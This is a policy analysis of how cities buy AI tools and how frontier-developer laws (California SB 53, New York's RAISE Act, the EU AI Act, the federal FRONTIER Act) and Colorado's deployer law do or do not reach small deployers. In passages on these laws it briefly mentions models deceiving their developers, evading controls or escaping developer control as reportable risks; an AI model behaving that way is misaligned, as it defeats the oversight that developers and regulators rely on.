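The most direct way for a city to catch small purchases, such as a $20 subscription, is to review every AI tool regardless of price. In one city, employees must file a request with IT before using any AI system for work, unless it is on a list of approved tools. Another city added a box to its purchasing software for employees to tick if a purchase involves AI. Reviewers can keep the work manageable by approving a grammar checker in a day and spending their time on systems that decide who gets a service. A city can do this without concessions from vendors, but it needs someone to do the reviews. The process also relies on employees to disclose what they use, so one city ran an anonymous survey.

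Buying together addresses bargaining power more directly. Royall argues that no single city has enough leverage to set standards for the market, and that cities should combine their purchases and agree on shared performance standards. Ten towns that would each spend $5,000 could negotiate once, as a single $50,000 customer. The towns could also compare the errors they find, much like the pooling of test cases between small hospitals.

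The GovAI Coalition and Pavilion, a procurement company, launched the AI Contract Hub, where governments can search the coalition's collection for contracts to copy or piggyback on (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). Governments can get good terms this way with little effort if the first city negotiated well, but they will get the vendor's standard terms if that is what the first city accepted. The hub would therefore be most useful if someone marked which contracts had strong clauses on testing and audits.

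Statewide contracts work in much the same way, but the lead buyer is larger. Hugo, a chief information officer in a large city, said that cities have strong incentives to use them because the state gets low prices and has "all the compliance". States have begun to write AI terms. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions*, for example, require contractors to track and disclose the quality of the data used to train generative AI. A town that joins a state contract may get protections it could not have negotiated alone.

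A town that buys AI through a state agency's contract may lack clauses it needs. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services (2025) tells agencies to choose the clauses from its template that suit their use, and expects vendors to negotiate over them. A state agency buying a chatbot to draft newsletters could reasonably leave out a clause on bias. If a town then used the same contract for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, it would lack that clause. The town should compare its own use with the state's before it signs.

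Several of Johnson and colleagues' interviewees wanted shared certification, in which an outside body would test a product once for everybody. Cities now often look for SOC 2 or ISO certificates, which cover a company's general practices, such as security controls, but not how often an AI system is wrong. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the GovAI Coalition not to base its own quality certificate on fact sheets alone, which is sensible because many vendors left out their results. A certificate based on real tests would help small cities most, because they could require it in one line of a solicitation. They would still need to check that the tested version and conditions resembled their own.

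University partners can evaluate AI tools for cities that have no analyst to do it. One city worked with academic researchers to evaluate a pilot of a generative AI tool. A town near a university could do the same at little cost, although the work may stop when students graduate or grants end, and the vendor still has to allow access. Cities should also be careful about tools that researchers bring with them. Eslami and colleagues note that some cities obtained predictive policing tools free through academic collaborations, which avoided the usual oversight, as Palantir's gift did.

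The EU has model clauses that public buyers can attach to AI contracts, and the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists them beside GovAI's. These clauses save a town from drafting its own but give it no extra power to make a vendor sign. European buyers have an advantage over American cities because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices. A buyer of such a system can therefore request documents that the vendor must prepare anyway.

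Federal purchasing rules offer American cities limited help. A Biden administration memo set requirements for how federal agencies bought AI, including extra assessments for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Several of the interviewed city employees borrowed ideas from it, but it did not bind their cities. The Trump administration withdrew the memo, and its April 2025 replacements are also addressed to federal agencies. State and local law determine a city's cost thresholds, and each city largely decides what to ask vendors and whether to review a free tool.

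For a town with few staff, the best approach is probably to review every tool briefly and use a state or shared contract for any tool that affects residents' rights. The review needs only a few questions and an official who can reject a tool. Such a contract provides legal work and testing requirements that the town can't afford to develop itself.

### Have contract terms prevented harm?

The Federation of American Scientists calls procurement "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. There is little evidence that contract clauses have changed a product or prevented harm.

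Johnson and colleagues report some successes. A drone vendor disclosed where its autonomous system was inaccurate, and the city wrote rules to keep the drones out of those places. Rebecca rejected a product because its vendor would not disclose its performance. Both decisions may well have protected residents, but they changed the city's plans rather than the product. Some employees also negotiated safeguards with vendors, though the study did not measure whether these reduced errors. Everett's contract is only five months old, and the signed terms show what Govstream promised but not how well the software works.

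A city that refuses to buy a product may protect its own residents, but the vendor can sell the same version to the next town. The SafeRent settlement changed a product for landlords across the country, but rejected applicants had to sue to get it. Contract terms could have a similar reach if enough cities insisted on them, but vendors often refuse them, which suggests that cities are not close to that point yet.

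Procurement also does little when the customer wants the harmful feature. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, chose its own fraud rules against advice. A stronger contract would have given the agency more power over its vendors, which was not what claimants needed. Some deployers never buy the system they use, such as Florida police departments that search Pinellas County's shared face-matching database.

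For these reasons, Johnson and colleagues doubt that governments can fix the market through their purchases alone, and raise the possibility of regulating vendors directly. Several city employees wondered why they had to bargain for things like basic honesty about how a vendor would use residents' data. They thought the law should require it of every vendor.

Public procurement rules don't cover private purchases, so they miss private hospitals and most of the landlords, law firms and employers that use AI. A private firm may benefit if a vendor improves a product for its government customers and sells the same version to everyone. It can also download the GovAI fact sheet for free, but a two-lawyer office that pays $20 a month can't realistically make a vendor fill it in.

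## Whether laws aimed at frontier developers reach small deployers

Some laws now regulate AI companies directly, as several of the city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted. The main American examples, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to a few very large companies and mostly concern disasters, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act has wider rules for general-purpose models, including one that requires developers to give information to companies that build products on their models.

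### Who counts as a frontier developer

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed to produce many kinds of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations is a frontier model, and the company that trained it is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

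New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026 she signed an overhauled version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

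The EU's AI Act reaches more companies. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market has some duties, with exceptions for certain open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

All three leave out organisations that only use a model. Under the American laws, SB 53 and RAISE, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to someone else, so a police department that subscribes to a chatbot does not count as deploying it.

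Most vendors that adapt a frontier model also fall outside SB 53. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A legal-research company that uses 10^22 operations to adjust someone else's model has used one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

### What the laws require

Under both American laws, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects the model from theft, and uses outside assessors.

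By the time it releases a new frontier model, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. A small deployer can read these reports, but the laws don't require developers to include the model's error rate on ordinary tasks.

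The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

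Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from such a catastrophe, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. California gives developers 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours, but both require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Members of the public can also file reports, but a public defender whose client spent months in jail after a false face match would have nothing to report under either law, because no frontier model was involved and a wrongful arrest isn't a critical safety incident.

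The incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, and New York's new office will do so from 2028. These summaries may help legislators, but a hospital won't be able to tell from them which product failed.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. New York's law allows up to $3 million for repeat violations and gives injured people no right to sue under it. In both states, smaller frontier developers have duties, but these penalties apply only to large ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

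EU law comes closer to what a vendor or small deployer might need. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that providers of general-purpose models must make information and documentation available to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. A company selling a legal-research tool in Europe can therefore ask what the underlying model can and can't do, but a law firm that only subscribes to the tool doesn't have the same right. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

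### Five systems under these laws

The table applies these laws to five systems, as if each were in use today in a place where the laws apply. It leaves out other parts of the EU Act, some of which put duties on deployers.

| System | SB 53 and RAISE | EU general-purpose rules | Harm or alleged harm | Does a duty address the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face matcher | Not covered | Not covered | Wrongful arrests | No |
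| MiDAS | Not covered | Not covered | False findings of fraud | No |
| Hospital sepsis model | Not covered | Not covered | Missed cases and false alarms | No |
| Tenant-screening score | Not covered | Not covered | Rejection of reliable tenants with vouchers | No |
| Chatbot in a small law firm | Developer covered if the model is large enough | Developer covered | Invented citations | Only indirectly, through information about the model |

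A face matcher, a sepsis model and a tenant score each do one job, so none of them is a foundation model, however much computing power its developer used. MiDAS followed if-then rules that people had written, rather than learning from data.

Only the chatbot is likely to run on a frontier model. The court decisions it invents can make a law firm's client lose a case, but most of the developer's duties concern harm on the scale of 50 deaths. The transparency report might help a little if the developer listed legal research among the uses it advises against. But courts have been warning lawyers about invented citations since 2023, so another warning on a developer's website would probably change little.

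These laws miss the harms because they exempt four of the five systems and because their duties don't cover everyday errors. Fixing only one of these gaps would not be enough. If California dropped its computing threshold and its requirement that a model be general-purpose, the company behind the face matcher would have to publish a framework on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which would not help Robert Dillon. If California instead kept the thresholds but extended the duties to everyday errors, the chatbot's developer might have to measure how often it invents citations, but the other four systems would still be exempt.

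MiDAS shows how high the threshold for a catastrophe is. Michigan's refunds and its $20 million settlement came to about $41 million, roughly 4% of the definition's $1 billion. The total excludes foreclosures and bankruptcies, but those seem unlikely to make up the difference, and they did not happen in a single incident.

Coverage could change as vendors rebuild old products on frontier models. For example, a benefits agency might replace its if-then rules with a chatbot, built on a frontier model, that reads claimants' letters. The model's developer would have duties under SB 53, but the agency would not, and a wrongly refused claim would still not count as a catastrophe under the law.

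California's legislators left small deployers out of SB 53 deliberately. The law's findings describe its subject as "the very most advanced" systems and state the legislature's wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 53 also leaves every other legal duty in place, so someone harmed by a tenant score can still use housing law. It is unfair to blame the law for omitting what it was never meant to cover, but a legislator would be wrong to think it deals with AI in police departments or clinics.

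### Why start with developers?

There are far fewer developers than deployers. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign five to each of ten frontier developers. If it assigned them to police departments instead, each inspector would have to cover about 350 departments, not counting hospitals or landlords. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026, praised the bill for covering only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

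Developers also have money and access that their customers lack. Dozens of researchers and organisations made this point in April 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, in an open letter titled *General Purpose AI Poses Serious Risks, Should Not Be Excluded From the EU's AI Act*. They objected to letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, because that would shift the burden to companies further down the chain that lack the resources or access to deal with it. A two-lawyer firm can't inspect a model's training data or retrain the model, whatever checks the terms of use require.

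The signatories were thinking of both disasters and ordinary harms such as bias. Their argument supports putting duties on developers, but it gives no reason to limit those duties to catastrophes, as SB 53 largely does.

A developer's correction also reaches every customer. If a developer halves the rate at which its chatbot invents citations, it helps all lawyers who use it, careful or not, and people who can't afford a lawyer. Training each lawyer to check citations would take years and would miss the people who represent themselves. The SafeRent settlement had a similar reach, although SafeRent is not a frontier developer. This is therefore an argument for regulating whoever controls the product, which for a tenant score is a medium-sized vendor that no frontier law covers.

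Catastrophic risk is the strongest reason to regulate frontier developers first. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a town that uses it to summarise meetings can neither discover nor remove that ability. Some dangers, such as a theft from the developer or an internal system that evades its controls, may also arise before any customer has the model, so a rule for deployers would come too late to prevent them.

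Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so. Compliance costs may put organisations off using AI at all, which reduces demand for better models. They cite the EU Act and similar state bills as examples. A small deployer such as a rural hospital may go without a useful tool if it needs a lawyer to adopt it.

They are also sceptical of computing thresholds like the one in SB 53. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. Models like o1 also improve when they have more computing power to work through a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Counting the operations is hard too, because a regulator would have to decide whether to include a failed training run, or the computing power that another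 model used to produce the training data.

For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on the developer's spending. The difference could matter to a small firm whose cheap chatbot runs on a small model from a large developer, because that model may fall below SB 53's threshold. A law based on spending could cover the developer's work on all its models, but the small firm would benefit only if the law's duties were relevant to its own problems.

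Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems out of their proposal and accept that harmful uses may need new laws. They mainly want to help the government and the public understand frontier risks before those risks become obvious. Finding a benefits agency's mistakes takes less of that kind of research, since reading ten files would have exposed the mistakes in Michigan.

### Companies between the developer and the deployer

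Williams and colleagues study an intermediate group they call downstream developers, meaning people and companies that modify another developer's general-purpose model, for example by training it further on medical records or connecting it to other software. Many vendors that sell to small deployers fit this description. The paper does not cover those who use a model without changing it, such as the two-lawyer firm.

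A modification can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. The original developer can't predict every change that thousands of customers will make, and those customers may not know enough about the original model to see what they have broken. A police department and its face-matching vendor have much the same problem.

Williams and colleagues consider three responses. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, perhaps by requiring them to test modified models for new dangers. It could require the original developer to limit what others may change, or it could rely on voluntary guidance and clearer rules about who pays for damage. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers, and regulating downstream developers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

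Their caution is sensible for rare, severe dangers, because few modifications will create them and many downstream developers are small. It is less convincing for everyday errors. If a vendor adapts a model to write medical notes, the vendor is best placed to measure how often the notes omit a symptom. The developer of the original model doesn't have the clinic's recordings, and the clinic has little time to check. A rule that required only this measurement would cost the vendor far less than testing for weapons knowledge.

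Under the EU's AI Act, modifying a model can create a new one with duties of its own. But according to Williams and colleagues, the AI Office has indicated that it expects this to apply to very few downstream developers. Most vendors between a frontier developer and a clinic will therefore receive information under the general-purpose rules without having to produce much themselves.

### Why start with deployers?

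The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out much of the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and computers did, and argue that its risks depend heavily on how people use it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish an advertisement from part of a fraud. Defences against fraud therefore work better in places like email filters and banks, where more of that context is visible.

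The Fargo case fits this argument. Two neighbouring police departments had the same match to Angela Lipps, but only one sought her arrest. Rules on developers cannot explain that difference, and a limit on what can support an arrest warrant would have protected her even with the same software.

Context determines who gets hurt and how badly, but some products would do harm almost anywhere. SafeRent's tenant score allegedly ignored housing vouchers for every landlord who used it, and a careful landlord could only partly correct for this by reading references. Some of the Arkansas errors were also in the code itself.

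A simpler objection is that much of the harmful software is far less advanced than frontier models. Four of the five systems in the table could exist without large language models, so even a perfect law on frontier developers wouldn't change them. This objection is hard to answer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't try to.

Some recent proposals would help deployers without regulating frontier models. Richwine and colleagues propose using rural-health money to build AI skills, and Emily Royall proposes joint purchasing by cities. A trained hospital analyst can find a badly set alert threshold whether the model came from a large company or a university. However, these proposals need funding every year, while a state can pass a transparency law for frontier developers for much less money.

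Policies aimed at deployers also do little to prevent the worst disasters. A hospital can check its sepsis alerts, but it can't do much about a model that helps a stranger release a virus. Someone who thinks such disasters are likely within a few years could reasonably prioritize regulating frontier developers, even if they accept everything above about police departments and landlords.

### Do the two aims compete?

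Legislators and their staff have limited time, so work on frontier models could keep them from dealing with tenant scores. There is little evidence of this in the states, which enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025, including SB 53. A crowded agenda probably matters more in Congress, which has passed very little on AI.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require model cards from frontier developers. Meanwhile, the federal rule that makes vendors disclose similar facts about hospitals' predictive tools ends on December 28, though such tools are already scoring patients. Different parts of the government made these choices for different reasons, so one didn't cause the other.

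New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running the RAISE Act, in shares set by the Department of Financial Services, so the state could hire specialists in frontier models without taking their salaries from a programme for rural clinics. Skilled staff are harder to share than money, because an attorney general's lawyers can't work on two investigations at once.

The aims can support each other when information passes down the chain. The EU requires model developers to inform companies that build on their models, which could help vendors answer the training-data questions on the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish broad summaries of their training data, which a city can read without negotiating with anyone.

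States could extend this cheaply by adding everyday error rates to the transparency reports that SB 53 and RAISE already require. A developer that markets its model to lawyers could report how often the model invents a citation on a standard set of questions. The developer could run the test once for all its customers, and law firms could use the results to compare products, though they would not learn how the model performs on their own cases. Added reporting would do nothing for the other four systems, for which legislators would have to write rules on vendors or uses.

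### Federal proposals to override state law

The two aims conflict more seriously if Congress offers national rules on frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws (preemption). The consequences for small deployers and the people they affect depend on whether Congress would override only state laws on how companies develop models or also those on how organisations use them.

In 2025 Congress considered a proposal that would have done both. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. A critical fact sheet on the Senate Commerce Committee's website listed facial recognition and automated decision engines among the systems the proposal would cover. Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, but the Senate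 removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower approach on June 4, 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban expressly exempted state laws on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

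The draft would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, which also requires independent audits. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would also have overridden California's law on training-data summaries. A small city would have kept its own AI rules but lost a free source of information about the models in the products it uses.

The boundary between development and use is also unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers, or require documents before a system goes into use. For example, a state might require vendors to test hiring software for bias before selling it. The state could call this a rule about hiring, but a vendor could argue that it regulates development, because fixing the bias means retraining the model. A court would have to decide, and a vendor might delay testing until then.

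Critics had wider objections. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought state laws on child safety and consumer protection already did much more for Americans than the draft would. But the draft's exception for laws on use should have protected many of those state laws, so his point is stronger as a criticism of what the draft left out.

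Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts the companies above it partly by what they spend, which moves closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. A company above the threshold would count as a large frontier developer if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety work continuously. The government could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

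The bill would override much less state law than the June version. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on developers of frontier AI concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The bill expressly preserves state rules on deployers and users, along with procurement rules, child-protection laws and laws that apply to everyone. The summary refers to "new" obligations but names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets, so existing laws could be overridden too.

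The table compares the three proposals' likely effects on five rules, one of them hypothetical. A "yes" means the proposal would override the rule.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's training-data summaries | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Bias tests before vendors sell hiring software (hypothetical) | Yes | Unclear | No |
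| Indiana's limit on arrests after face matches | Probably | No | No |
| Michigan's ban on fraud findings by computer alone | Probably | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore change little for small deployers and the people they affect. A town could still restrict its police department's searches or demand error rates in a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the act would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Those are serious criticisms of a frontier safety law, but they have little to do with wrongful arrests or benefits decisions.

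*FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it the day it was introduced. In September, Senate negotiators produced a different draft. It would give AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws.

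The wording of that override could matter more to a tenant or a benefit claimant than anything else in the bill. If it copied the FRONTIER Act, states could keep regulating landlords, employers and police. If it covered state AI laws in general, it could cancel the rules for small deployers and replace them with duties on companies that didn't build the software those deployers use.

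## Laws that put duties on deployers, and exemptions for small ones

A law on deployers can reach a landlord or a town directly, no matter who built the software. Colorado, New York City and the European Union have each passed one. New York City already requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software. Starting January 1, 2027, Colorado will require deployers to explain decisions that go against people. Starting December 2, 2027, the EU's AI Act will require deployers to supervise high-risk systems.

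### Colorado's first attempt

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care, legal services or essential government services. It mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which a system unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of such discrimination.

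A deployer also had to run a risk management programme that set out who would look for these risks and how. The programme had to be reasonable given a recognised standard, such as NIST's framework for AI risk, and the deployer's size and complexity. The deployer had to complete an impact assessment for each system, and repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, inputs and outputs, the risk of discrimination, any performance measures, and the plan for monitoring.

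Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the programme, the assessments and a public statement about their systems. To qualify, they had to use the system as its developer intended, avoid training it on their own data, and pass on any assessment the developer had given them. They still had to take reasonable care, tell people about the system, give reasons for adverse decisions, correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

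This threshold was sensible because an impact assessment by a very small deployer would rarely have revealed much. A landlord who can't see how a tenant score works could only repeat what the vendor told him. The act also had a gap for deployers of every size. Its duty of care covered only discrimination, so a system that made mistakes equally often for everyone could comply.

The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

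### The replacement and its four duties

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", defined as any technology that computes an output from personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The law applies when the output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer.

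Before using such a system, a deployer must notify the people the system will affect. A prominent sign or web link is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also explain the person's rights and how to find out more, including the system's name, its developer and the sources of the data.

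The person can then ask for corrections to factual errors in the data and for a human to reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the result, and must consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. But the deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The statute contains no exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, although law firms have disagreed about whether the earlier one survived. A deployer is any "person doing business in Colorado" that deploys a covered system, and none of the exceptions depends on the number of employees or on revenue. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reads the law the same way and adds that it applies to nonprofits. A very small firm might still argue that human review is not commercially reasonable for it, but it would owe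 the notice and the explanation.

California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they apply only to businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A landlord with 12 apartments therefore has duties in Colorado that he almost certainly would not have in California.

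The Colorado law might have helped Mary Louis, whom a Massachusetts property manager rejected because of her SafeRent score. A human reviewer would have had to consider her housing voucher and her landlord's reference, and the manager could not have refused all appeals without showing that review was commercially unreasonable. Correcting data would not have helped her if her credit records were accurate, because the law does not require anyone to correct a score.

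Colorado's attorney general is writing detailed rules. The August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would not let a landlord explain a rejection by citing "internal standards or policies". Naming the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. If a risk score was a main reason, the landlord would have to disclose the score and the data behind it.

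A small deployer needs information from its vendor to write such a letter. The law requires developers to supply the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. It drops a more useful requirement from the 2024 Act, which made developers describe how they had evaluated the system's performance before selling it. The change hurts deployers that can't run their own tests.

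### Public agencies, police and clinics

The statute's definition of a deployer doesn't explicitly include public agencies. Its phrase "doing business" is an odd description of a county welfare office, but the covered decisions include eligibility for "essential government services and public benefits", which governments mostly decide. Armstrong and Vivek (2026) assume in their fiscal note on the bill, *SB 26-189*, that state agencies must comply. The Colorado Municipal League's *2026 Colorado Laws Enacted Affecting Municipal Governments* (2026) lists the law among new unfunded mandates, duties the state imposes on towns without paying for them. Public agencies should plan to comply, although a court could read the definition more narrowly.

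The new definition also covers older software. When Colorado passed the 2024 Act, its budget analysts assumed that it did not apply to the state's existing benefits systems, because programmers had written those systems' rules. The 2026 definition requires only computation on personal data, so it could cover a tool like the one that cut home-care hours in Arkansas.

Michigan's MiDAS would be a harder case. The Colorado law excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, and an unemployment agency could argue that this exclusion covers its whole system. If a court agreed, people accused of fraud would have fewer rights under the law than people whose benefits the agency cut for some other reason.

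Business groups want the rules to exclude simple software more broadly. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks the attorney general in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to confirm that the rules don't cover "if-then" cut-offs, since these involve no discretion of their own. That's accurate, but it's a poor reason to exclude them. MiDAS and the Arkansas tool both followed fixed rules, and people needed an explanation because nobody was exercising discretion.

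The law's covered decisions do not include arrests, so a Colorado police department that arrested the wrong person after a face match would not have to give him notice, an explanation or a review under this law.

Hospitals and clinics are largely exempt too, because most of the law doesn't apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must provide fuller information if a system helps decide who qualifies for financial assistance. Medical devices under FDA oversight have a separate exemption. An independent hospital could therefore run an untested sepsis model with no duty under this law to check it. The four duties would also suit sepsis alerts poorly, because a patient whom the model misses needs treatment within hours, and a letter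 within 30 days would come too late.

### Enforcement and xAI's lawsuit

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give a deployer 60 days to fix the problem, if it can be fixed. Deployers that break the law knowingly or repeatedly get no grace period. A rejected tenant cannot sue under the new law, though she keeps her rights under existing discrimination law. The law also voids contract terms that would make a deployer pay for a vendor's own discrimination.

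The legislature provided $46,190 to write the rules, enough for two fifths of a lawyer's time for one year. Armstrong and Vivek expect the attorney general's office to handle complaints with its existing staff, along with complaints about every other kind of deceptive trade practice.

For now the office can't enforce the law. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the 2024 Act, and the attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing it. A federal court then barred him from even opening an investigation until it had ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also applies to any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October.

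The order could have lasting effects because it bars enforcement against violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling, according to the text quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine. If the judge rules on March 1, 2027, a landlord who ignored the law from January 1 to March 15 would never face enforcement for those ten weeks under the order as written.

The attorney general revised the rules on October 6, held a hearing on October 26, and must adopt a final version by January 1. At the hearing stage, business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that the promise is not binding, and wants at least 12 months between the final rules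 and the first duties. His request is reasonable for small deployers, which would otherwise have a few weeks at most to read the final rules and write their notices.

### A failed exemption and the cost of compliance

In an August 2025 special session, a Colorado legislator proposed a much broader exemption for small organisations. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning artificial intelligence systems* (HB25B-1009) would have amended the 2024 Act to exempt businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, and local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents. It would also have limited the Act to decisions about employment and public safety.

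The bill lasted one day. Its sponsor, Representative Weinberg, asked the committee to postpone it indefinitely, and the committee agreed by 8 votes to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB25B-1009* (2025). Because the sponsor himself requested this, the bill's defeat is weak evidence of what legislators think of small-firm exemptions.

The case for an exemption rests on fixed costs. Suppose a programme and an impact assessment cost $6,000 a year, whatever the deployer's size. Suppose also that half of decisions go against the applicant, each rejection requires a ten-minute letter, and one in ten rejected applicants asks for a review, which takes an hour. At $30 an hour, the letters and reviews cost $8 per rejection, or $4 per decision.

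| Decisions a year | Programme and assessment, per decision | Letters and reviews, per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $300 | $4 |
| 2,000 | $3 | $4 |
| 200,000 | $0.03 | $4 |

If compliance has a fixed cost *F* and each of *n* decisions costs *v* to handle, the cost per decision is *F*/*n* + *v*. A landlord who makes 20 decisions a year pays 10,000 times as much per decision for the same assessment as a company that makes 200,000. These numbers are invented. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost, so there are no official figures to use instead.

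The benefits are just as uneven. If the assessment cut wrongful rejections from 4% of decisions to 2%, the landlord would prevent one wrongful rejection every two and a half years, at a cost of $15,000. The large company would prevent 4,000 a year, at $1.50 each. A legislator who considered only these figures would exempt the landlord.

For a rejected applicant, losing a home is no less serious when the landlord is small. Small deployers are also less likely to have tested their systems themselves. Independent hospitals, for example, are much less likely than hospitals in larger systems to test their predictive models. An exemption for small deployers therefore tends to remove legal protection from people whom testing already protects less.

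The 2025 bill would have exempted most Colorado cities and towns, since only about a dozen of some 270 had more than 100,000 residents in the 2020 census. The same threshold would have exempted Jacksonville Beach and Florence, but not Fargo.

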